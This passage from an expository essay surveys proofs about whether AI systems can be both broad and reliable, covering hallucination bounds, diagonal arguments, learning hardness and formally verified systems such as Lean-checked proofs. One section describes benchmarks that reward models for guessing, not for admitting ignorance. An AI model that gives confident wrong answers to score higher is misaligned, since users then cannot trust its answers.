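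Computation time can still be an obstacle. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample for some classes, even though a computer can quickly find a rule that fits the data and quickly sample from any known rule. If the valid outputs were signed messages, learning to produce new ones from examples would amount to forging signatures.

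### Facts that appear only once

Learning to imitate a corpus can by itself lead a language model to generate falsehoods. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a bound on how often this happens, and Das and Srivastava (2026) restate and extend it in *Innovation*. The bound applies to *calibrated* models. Here, a model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability have the same total probability under the model as in the distribution that produced the corpus.

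Suppose 20% of new statements from the source would be facts missing from the corpus, a share called the *missing mass*. A model that only repeats the corpus is miscalibrated, because it gives all its probability to facts in the corpus when their real share is 80%. A calibrated model must give about 20% to unseen statements. If nothing in the corpus indicates which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The hallucination rate is therefore at least the missing mass minus the model's miscalibration and an error term.

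Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates it. If we remove a random statement from the corpus, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once. The next statement from the source has about the same chance of containing a new fact, because the corpus it is compared with is only one statement larger.

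Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a *base model*, meaning a model before any further training on feedback, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their exact theorem covers questions with arbitrary answers and training data that sometimes contain "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

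error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers per question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ now measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it gives no information. An efficient algorithm nearly matches the bound when N is large, so for such facts s is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

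The bound depends on how often each fact recurs, and breadth affects it only by changing that frequency. Suppose a corpus contains a million mentions of birthdays, spread randomly over a million equally famous people. About 37% of the mentions concern someone who appears only once. With ten million mentions, the share falls to about 0.005%. If the number of people also grows tenfold, the share returns to 37%. As in PAC learning, covering more unrelated facts takes proportionally more data, and a calibrated model with enough data can be both broad and accurate.

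### From classifying to generating

Kalai and colleagues derive the singleton bound from a general link between generating valid text and recognising it. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid strings from the training distribution and half are invalid strings chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test by labelling a string "valid" if it gives the string a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of possible invalid strings. Let V be the number of valid ones. Then

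generation error ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − V/E − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often training strings and the model's own outputs fall above the threshold. The proof is short:

1. Each invalid string above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E. The share of invalid strings that the model misclassifies is therefore at most the probability that it outputs one of them.
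2. Up to δ, the share of valid test strings that fall below the threshold equals the probability that the model outputs any string below it, valid or not.
3. The V valid strings contribute at most V × 1/E to that probability, and the rest comes from invalid strings.
4. Adding the two shares gives at most the model's total error, plus V/E, plus δ. Each share counts for half the test, so their sum is twice the misclassification rate.

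Whatever causes poor classification can therefore also cause errors in generation. If birthdays are missing from the data, the model can't recognise the right ones. A model may also be too simple for its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common and no other endings are possible, it is wrong at least half the time. A better model doesn't have this problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

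### Does giving up calibration help?

A model could in principle avoid the missing-mass bound by being miscalibrated, but Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that produces new statements also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. Since they assume that the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate.

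The result assumes, like the original bound, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the corpus. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, on average at most a millionth of the model's new statements are true, no matter which ones it chooses. A model whose output is 10% new statements should then produce falsehoods almost 10% of the time.

In its basic form, the Kalai–Vempala bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data alone could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on corpus size, so they rule this out for a model that keeps producing new statements. More data can still reduce how much the model innovates.

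The assumption fits birthdays well, but it excludes any pattern that extends from seen statements to unseen ones, as Wolpert's uniform average did. The sum of 48,213 and 9,377 may not appear in any corpus, but a calculator can still get it right. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the corpus could produce it, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it outputs something Wikipedia lacks, even if it is correct. The theorem shows that a model can't reliably invent arbitrary facts, which is much weaker than the claim that every original output carries a risk of error.

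### Answering what is known and declining the rest

Some papers claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, usually by a diagonal argument. Kalai and colleagues reply that their own bounds make it inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a database with answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

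If the database is correct, every answer is correct. The system accepts any question, and the calculator lets it produce unlimited valid outputs that it has never seen. It avoids the missing-mass bound because it doesn't imitate its training data. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than people write it, so it is badly miscalibrated as a model of text. It avoids the innovation result because its only new statements come from a rule that produces true ones. Its weakness is that it can't answer questions outside the database and the calculator.

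Ordinary training tends to make δ small for a base model. If the share of the model's outputs above the threshold differed from the share of training strings above it, scaling the probabilities of those strings up or down would improve the model's fit to the data. Later training can change this. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning.

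"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the remaining hallucination to how developers test their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining. It proposes that each question include a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 70% sure would lose two points on average by answering. For t = 0.5, the penalty is one point, and the same answer would gain 0.4 points on average. A model with well-calibrated confidence does best by answering whenever its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise.

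## Which proof techniques could establish a general limit?

A proof that no AI system can be both broad and reliable has to cover every system of some kind, including ones nobody has built yet. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys proofs this general and sorts them by mechanism into deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Proofs about learning systems rely mostly on six techniques.

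| Technique | What it quantifies over | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and averaging | Every learner with limited data, and all possible targets | Failure on the targets that occur in practice |
| Shattering | Every learner with limited data, and all targets and distributions for one hypothesis class | Failure on one given distribution, or with more data |
| Two indistinguishable worlds | Every learner that has to answer, and a pair of targets that produce the same data | Failure when an assumption excludes one of the pair, or when the learner may abstain |
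| Missing mass | Every calibrated generator, and facts without a pattern | Failure on facts that recur or follow from a rule |
| Diagonalisation | Every program on a list, and one target built from their outputs | How often the errors occur, or that anyone cares about the target |
| Reduction from a hard problem | Every efficient learner, and a whole class of targets or distributions | Failure on one particular target, or failure of a predictor that people write by hand |

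Diagonalisation and reductions rely on real learners and predictors being computer programs. The other four techniques apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power.

### A target built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for each input text. They define a language model as any program that always returns an output, and training takes it through a series of states, one for each number of examples seen. The model hallucinates if each of these states differs from f on at least one input.

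The proof constructs f from the models' own outputs:

1. List the models, with all their training states, as M1, M2, M3 and so on. The list may be infinite, as long as a program can produce it. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time.
2. List all input texts as s1, s2, s3 and so on.
3. For s1, choose as the correct output any text that differs from M1's output. For s2, choose one that differs from the outputs of M1 and M2, and continue in this way. Each step has only finitely many outputs to avoid and infinitely many texts to choose from.
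4. M1 is now wrong on every input, M2 on every input from s2 onwards, and M1,000 on every input from s1,000 onwards.

The name *diagonalisation* comes from a simpler version of the argument, which uses a table of outputs with one row per model and one column per text. Changing the entries on the diagonal makes each model wrong at least once.

As with Putnam's sequence, a program can compute f by running the models on the list, so f defeats those models but not every program. If the list contains only the training states of a single model, the theorem implies that every model has a target that defeats it at every stage of training. This is a limit on breadth over targets, and it goes further than the no-free-lunch theorems in one respect, because the same target defeats the learner however many examples it receives.

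Xu and colleagues infer that real language models must hallucinate too, since their formal world is part of the real one. But their proof uses a peculiar f, which defines the right answer to a question as something certain models do not output, and the proof does not connect this f to the questions people ask. Their definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know" whenever f gives some other output. The system with a database and a calculator that Kalai and colleagues described never gives a wrong answer, but by this definition it would hallucinate on every question it declines.

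The diagonal argument is also much weaker when there are only finitely many inputs. Someone could assign each of 1,048,576 different mushroom guides its own kind of mushroom, and define the correct label for that kind as the opposite of the guide's. This guarantees that every guide is wrong about at least one kind, but it doesn't guarantee any further errors. If the list contained every possible guide, one of them would label every kind correctly.

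### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single target on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute this target, since that program would be a model without errors. They also prove that a learner can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small for every target, including this one.

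Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose input 1 occurs half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is 1 in 1,048,576. Something similar can happen with any distribution over texts, because some finite set of texts always accounts for at least 99.9% of the probability.

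The proof uses a version of the memorising learner that returns an empty text for any input it hasn't seen. It picks a length that few inputs exceed. Only finitely many texts are no longer than that, so with enough examples the learner has seen almost all of the ones it will meet in use. This requires the training inputs to be independent draws from the distribution met in use, and the training answers to be correct.

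To fix the number of examples in advance, the designer must also know a minimum share of inputs that fall within each length. This minimum must approach 100% as the length grows. Without this knowledge, the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem rules out any fixed number of examples, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. The error probability still falls towards zero for any single distribution as the data grow, but the designer can't know in advance how much data will be enough.

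The amount of data is enormous even for very short inputs. Suppose that 99.5% of inputs have at most ten characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, which allows about 214 trillion texts. For a 99% chance of an error below 1%, the bound in the proof is about 1.6 billion billion examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable for any learner if the target can be anything.

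They conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit that the diagonal argument proves. This is a fair reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is not a reason to expect reliable models, because the data the theorem requires may be impossible to collect. The theorem also covers only average-case error, whereas Floridi's certainty is a worst-case measure, and people trying to make a system fail will look for the rare inputs on which it errs.

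### A program that checks the system's answer

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning, also uses a diagonal argument, but against a single system. In the rough version, a program runs the system to predict whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite. This fails if the system sometimes runs forever or answers at random. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem by using a program that never runs the system and only checks a record of a run.

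Let A be the AI system. Its task is to determine whether a given program stops on every input, and it may abstain. The self-referring program, G, takes two inputs. One is a program P, and the other is a text T that is supposed to be a complete record, step by step, of A answering the question about P. G does the following:

1. If T is not a valid record of A working on P, or if the answer in it is anything but "yes", stop.
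2. Otherwise, run P with P and T as its inputs, and output the word "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.

Suppose A is accurate, so it never gives a false answer. Checking a record takes finite time, and G runs P only if A has answered that P always stops. That answer must be true, so G stops on every input.

But an accurate A cannot give this answer. If it answered "yes" about G, there would be a record T of that run, and someone could start G with G and T as inputs. G would then run itself on the same two inputs and put "Not" in front of the output. No text is the same as itself with "Not" in front, so this run could never finish, and the "yes" would be false. A can't answer "no" either, because G does stop.

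The argument so far proves only that G always stops if A is accurate, and A itself could prove this conditional statement. To conclude that G always stops, people must also assume that A is accurate, which is what Panigrahy and Sharan mean by trust. If A adopted the same assumption and answered "yes", its answer would make the assumption false.

Under the definition, people can trust A on the basis of testing instead of proof, and their trust can be mistaken. The human solution therefore depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, G might run forever on some input, and the people who trusted A would be wrong.

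One contrived program is enough to prove the theorem because the definition of human-level reasoning requires the system to solve *every* instance that a person can provably solve. A system could fail on G and still outperform people on every question they would think to ask. Developers could train a new version of A to handle G, but the new version would have a self-referring program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case, but suggest that programs which call a general-purpose system may not be so unusual.

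The same standard would also distinguish one person's reasoning from another's. If a program could check Bob's reasoning the way G checks A's, then Alice, who trusts Bob, could solve a problem that Bob could not. Few people would conclude from this that Bob doesn't reason at a human level. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that human and AI reasoning differ on some instances, not that human reasoning is superior overall.

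The result also holds when the question is whether a program stops within a finite number of steps. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a trillion steps by running it for that long. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, for any such limit, there is a program that does not stop in time, and that people who trust the system can prove this with a short proof of fixed length. An accurate system has to abstain on that program unless the system itself runs for nearly the full number of steps. They prove similar results for whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and for a weaker kind of accuracy, in which the probability that the system answers "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting.

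### Can anyone certify a system that rewrites itself?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that only narrow AI can be certified to stay safe. He considers systems that modify their own code and asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a safe system will still be safe after its next modification.

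Gumbau Mezquita's proof uses *Rice's theorem*, a generalisation of Turing's result about whether programs stop. The theorem concerns properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. He applies this to the property "the next modification leaves the system's safety status unchanged". No algorithm can decide this property for every program if the modification rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets a few technical conditions.

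That theorem is correct, but he then concludes that certification is available only for systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which he classes as narrow. This doesn't follow, because the absence of one method for all programs does not rule out a proof for a particular program. A small example refutes the conclusion:

1. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer, which is always a whole number, to every input. Consider its answer to input 0.
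2. If this answer is even, the modification rule raises it by two and leaves all other answers as they were. If it is odd, the new version never answers anything.
3. The rule ruins every safe program with an odd answer, so the theorem applies. No algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety will survive.
4. A safe program that starts with the answer 0 will go on to 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it stays safe forever, because adding two to an even number gives an even number.

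The word "narrow" is misleading here too, because under this classification a language model that accepts any text in any language is narrow once its developers stop changing it. The theorem limits what can be certified about open-ended self-modification, and it does not depend on how broad a range of inputs a system accepts.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a verifier that looks at only finitely many of a system's outputs can miss violations in the rest, as any finite test can. But a verifier can also examine the code, which is enough to verify the copying program. He concedes that his main theorem need not apply if the system may make only certain kinds of modification, which would reduce its ability to improve itself. That seems the more useful conclusion, since developers could choose a set of modifications for which they have a proof.

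### Enough data but not enough time

A learner may have all the data it needs and still be unable to find a good rule in a reasonable time. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed how to turn a secure cipher into a learning problem of this kind. A simplified version of their argument uses RSA, a cipher in which anyone can scramble a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can unscramble it:

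1. The learner has to find the rule that takes a scrambled message and returns the last bit of the original.
2. An attacker who has only the public key can produce unlimited training data, by picking random messages, scrambling them and recording the last bit of each.
3. If an efficient learner could do noticeably better than guessing, the attacker could train it on these data and use its predictor on other people's messages.
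4. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can guess the last bit noticeably better than chance can recover the whole message. An efficient learner would therefore break the cipher.

This problem doesn't need much data. Two numbers of 2,048 bits each specify the rule, so there are at most 2^4,096 rules. The bound from counting rules then shows that about 284,000 examples are enough for a 99% chance of an error rate of at most 1%. A learner with unlimited time could try every rule and return one that fits. But if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can do much better than random guessing, however many examples it has time to read.

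Kearns and Valiant extended the idea to several simple-looking classes, including logical formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed amount of memory) and shallow circuits that resemble small neural networks. The limit applies whatever kind of program the learner returns, but it depends on the unproven assumption that the cipher is secure. A large quantum computer would break RSA, although other ciphers seem likely to withstand one.

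This limit applies to learners, not to finished systems, because anyone who holds the secret key can write a few lines of code that give the right bit for every scrambled message. A proof that a class is hard to learn shows only that some of its rules are hard, and the rule someone needs may not be one of them.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. The most detailed response is by Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, who restates their argument before criticising it.

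In the learning problem, the learner receives pairs of a situation and a behaviour. It has to return a program, within a given length limit, that picks a suitable behaviour more often than random guessing would. If 3 out of 100 possible behaviours suit each situation, guessing succeeds 3% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin that can be small but must not shrink too fast as the situations get longer. The learner needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. Because these requirements are so weak, a proof that the problem is intractable would be a very strong result.

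The proof is a reduction from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here, the data are inputs with yes/no labels, and one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to work out which. It is NP-hard, so an efficient method for solving it would also solve a vast range of problems for which nobody has found one. The reduction works like this:

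1. Suppose that an efficient learner for the situation–behaviour problem exists.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with inputs in place of situations and labels in place of behaviours.
3. Test the program that it returns on fresh data. If a perfect program exists, the learner has a fair chance of finding one that beats guessing, and repeated attempts make success very likely. If no short program beats chance, the learner cannot return one that does.
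4. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which should be impossible.

Guerzhoy objects to step 2. The inputs and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, but the learner was supposed to work on human behaviour. A learner could be good at predicting what people do and still be useless on data from an arbitrary source. The reduction works only if the learner has to succeed on every such distribution, and it was already well known that no efficient learner can do that if standard ciphers are secure.

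He shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable, even though neural networks do this successfully. The same proof would apply to telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to learn.

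van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they grant an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, ideal conditions that no real engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that these conditions make the task easier in some ways, but the demand to handle arbitrary distributions may make it harder in others. The result is then not a lower bound on anything an actual developer has to do.

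A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to cover learners whose inductive bias suits that behaviour, as the design of some neural networks suits photographs. One possible route starts from people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper. But if the training data include the intermediate steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner's failure is not very interesting, because other people without the key could not predict the result either, so a system that can't would still be human-like.

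Guerzhoy's objection applies to any reduction that proves hardness for a large class and then draws a conclusion about one member of that class. It leaves open whether learning human-like behaviour is feasible.

### How long would a proof have to be?

Floridi also names *proof complexity*, the study of how long the shortest proof of a statement must be in a given proof system. This could bear on the strongest guarantee, a proof that the system is correct on every input. If a guide asks n yes/no questions and the specification is a known formula, a proof can always check all 2^n combinations of answers, but this quickly becomes impractical as n grows. A lower bound from proof complexity would show that a particular guide has no much shorter proof of correctness, whereas Rice's theorem has no implications for any particular program.

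Researchers have proved such bounds for simple statements. In 1985, Armin Haken proved one for the *pigeonhole principle*, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a separate hole if there are only n holes. He showed that its shortest proofs grow exponentially with n in a system called resolution, where each step combines two statements of the form "a or b or c". But the principle has short proofs in systems that can express counting, so a bound for one proof system may not hold in a stronger one. Showing that *every* proof system needs very long proofs for some true logical formulas would show that P ≠ NP, which no one has yet proved.

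A conditional result is easier to prove. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that checking whether an AI system's policy is safe is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true in every case. If this is right, and if some such true formulas have no short proof in any proof system, as most researchers believe, then some safe policies have no short proof of safety either. This is again a worst-case statement about a large class of policies, whereas a developer needs a proof for only one system and can design that system to make the proof short. Yao's broader conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, doesn't follow.

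Nobody appears to have applied proof complexity to Floridi's conjecture. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* comes close, since it compares longer and shorter proofs about small models, but finding a proof only sets an upper limit on the length needed. A lower bound that supported Floridi would have to show that, for some family of ever broader tasks, the required proofs become infeasibly long for every system that performs the tasks correctly, including systems designed to be easy to verify. The copying program shows that this is false for some families, so the tasks would have to be hard for some reason other than their breadth.

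## What would count as a counterexample, and does one exist?

No one has proved in general that breadth and reliability exclude each other, so a counterexample might still refute the idea. Floridi asks for one, an AI system with both essentially perfect reliability and wide-ranging competence, and thinks it would point to a fundamentally new kind of architecture. But people could argue endlessly about whether a given system fits that description unless they settle five points before they look at it.

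### Five things to fix in advance

| What to fix | Too lenient, so a trivial system refutes the claim | Too strict, so nothing can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The domain and the measure of its breadth | A system that always prints one long random string counts as broad | Any domain counts as narrow once a system masters it |
| The specification | "Correct" means whatever the system outputs | "Correct" means something the system does not output |
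| The guarantee | 99% on one test is enough | The proof may assume nothing, not even that the hardware works |
| Abstention | The system may decline every question | The system must answer questions that have no answer |
| Learning | A table of answers that someone typed in counts as learned | Any hand-written part disqualifies the system |

Floridi's conjecture leaves the first point open. It covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems, which he explains in a footnote are systems of practical and theoretical interest, not trivial devices with extremely restricted domains. This definition is too vague to determine whether a particular system qualifies. If a defender may dismiss each counterexample as insufficiently expressive, no counterexample can refute the conjecture. Floridi is also suspicious of benchmarks that show both breadth and near-perfect accuracy, which creates a similar problem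 because near-perfect accuracy then counts as evidence against breadth.

The specification has to be independent of the system. Immediato's disproof set the two equal, which was enough to refute a claim about all systems but reveals little about real ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a practical case where they also coincide. A client asks an untrusted server to run a particular model on a query and wants proof that the server did so. The specification is "whatever this model outputs", so the model meets it on every input, even when its answer is false. The proof protects the client from a dishonest server, but it is no evidence that the model is reliable. The diagonal arguments in the previous section have the opposite fault, because they define the correct answer as one the models don't output.

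### Software with a proof

CompCert is a compiler that translates the programming language C into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it with the proof assistant Coq and proved that whenever it produces a translation, the translation behaves in a way that the original program allows. The proof covers infinitely many possible programs. The theorem still holds if CompCert rejects some programs, and Leroy pointed out that even a compiler that rejects everything would satisfy it. Only testing can show how many useful programs CompCert accepts.

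In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that a tool that tests compilers with random C programs had found errors in every compiler they tried. CompCert's errors were all outside the part that its proof covers, and about six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the proved part.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C follow a formal specification for every possible sequence of requests. The proof took about 20 person-years, and it assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of lower-level code work correctly.

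Floridi classifies certified kernel modules as narrow because they work only within precisely defined languages and environments, but his formula doesn't measure that restriction. "All texts of up to a million characters" is a very short description, whereas a description of all valid C programs up to that length has to include the rules of C. The formula therefore assigns a higher complexity to a compiler's input set than to that of a chatbot that accepts any text. If "broad" means able to handle unstructured inputs such as photographs and ordinary prose, verified software isn't broad, so it can't refute the claim.

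CompCert and seL4 were not trained on data either, but one part of CompCert shows how a learned component could fit into a verified system. A processor has only a few fast storage slots, so the compiler must choose which values to keep in them. CompCert uses an unverified program to make this choice and then runs a verified checker on the result. A trained neural network could replace the unverified program without weakening the proof.

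### High scores without a checker

Systems with high benchmark scores are usually learned, and many of them accept unstructured inputs, but a good average doesn't guarantee any particular answer. In 2025, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, and three former IMO winners graded them. Their grading is good evidence that those five proofs are correct, but not that the model's next proof will be.

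### A learned generator with a proof checker

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AI system had scored only 28 points at the IMO, but most of its solutions came with a much stronger guarantee. Its main component, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a *type*, which is a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* works out the type of a proposed proof by applying a fixed set of rules, and accepts the proof only if this type matches the statement. A system can combine the kernel with a language model as follows:

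1. Someone writes the question as a formal statement.
2. The model proposes a proof of the statement or of its negation.
3. The kernel checks the proposal.
4. If the kernel accepts, the system outputs the result and its proof. Otherwise the model tries again, and when time runs out the system outputs "don't know".

If the kernel is sound, the system never outputs a false result, even under distribution shift or when an adversary chooses the questions. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, however bad it is. The unanimity method from earlier, which answers only when all remaining rules agree, also stays correct under distribution shift, but it needs the true rule to be in its hypothesis class.

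The model determines only the coverage, and extra attempts can raise it. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability 1%, 300 attempts find a proof about 95% of the time. But coverage can't reach 100% of statements. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind leaves some statements about whole numbers neither provable nor refutable.

A claim about coverage also needs a time limit. Without one, a simple program could satisfy the claim by generating every possible text in order of length and passing each to the kernel. It would eventually find a proof of every provable statement, with no errors and no learning. But if a proof has 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, the program might have to try about 10^2,000 texts first. A learned model makes the search short enough to be useful.

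*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof trains on millions of problems that another program has translated into Lean, using the kernel's proof checks as feedback. For the hardest problems, it also generates millions of variants of the problem and trains on them. A mistranslated training problem does little harm, because AlphaProof still gets practice in proving the formal statement.

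People translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, as Particle News reports, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports full marks on every solved problem and a total of 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof therefore had 60% coverage on the five non-geometry problems and made no errors. It took up to three days on some problems, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

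### Four thousand research problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain mistakes.

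Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but one day of scrutiny is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

Techno-Science also reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result that answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of the problems, and about 156 of those results, covering 4% of the problems, have a Lean proof. A system that output only formally proved results would have answered that 4% and declined the rest. Its coverage could be higher, because OpenAI is still adding formal proofs and, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming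 Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes, released only the results it judged significant enough to publish.

A release two months earlier had the opposite strengths. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. The formal proofs are in Lean, which lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten are free of such gaps. But Willison (2026) observed that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had tried without success, so nobody outside the company could work out the coverage.

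It is also unclear how much of this success is due to the learned system. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly all of the October papers came from one AI agent answering a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that people helped write the Lean proofs for the August results. Who wrote a proof doesn't affect the kernel's guarantee that a formally proved theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to cite the release as a broad, reliable system that learned its abilities from data.

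### Models that prove their answers

A checker can confirm a claim by asking questions instead of reading a written proof. This is called an *interactive proof*, and it lets the checker confirm claims that it couldn't work out alone. Suppose a colour-blind forager holds two mushrooms that look the same to her, and a companion says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but he has to guess if the mushrooms are identical. If she repeats the test 20 times, the chance that he guesses right every time is one in 1,048,576.

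Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use this idea to define a *self-proving model*, which gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The definition combines three properties:

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every input.
- **Soundness.** For every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above a small number s, even with unlimited computing power.
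- **Verifiability.** On a random input from a stated distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β.

The first two are worst-case guarantees about the verifier. Only the third is about the model, and it is an average-case guarantee. It implies that the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s.

Amit and colleagues tested this on a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove an answer y, the model gives two integers a and b. The verifier checks that y divides both inputs and that a times the first input plus b times the second equals y. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the proof could be a = 4 and b = −5, since 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

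This check never accepts a wrong answer. Any number that divides both inputs also divides the sum, which is y, so no common divisor can be larger than y. If the model output 9, the check would require a and b that make the sum 9, but the sum is always a multiple of 18.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
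| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

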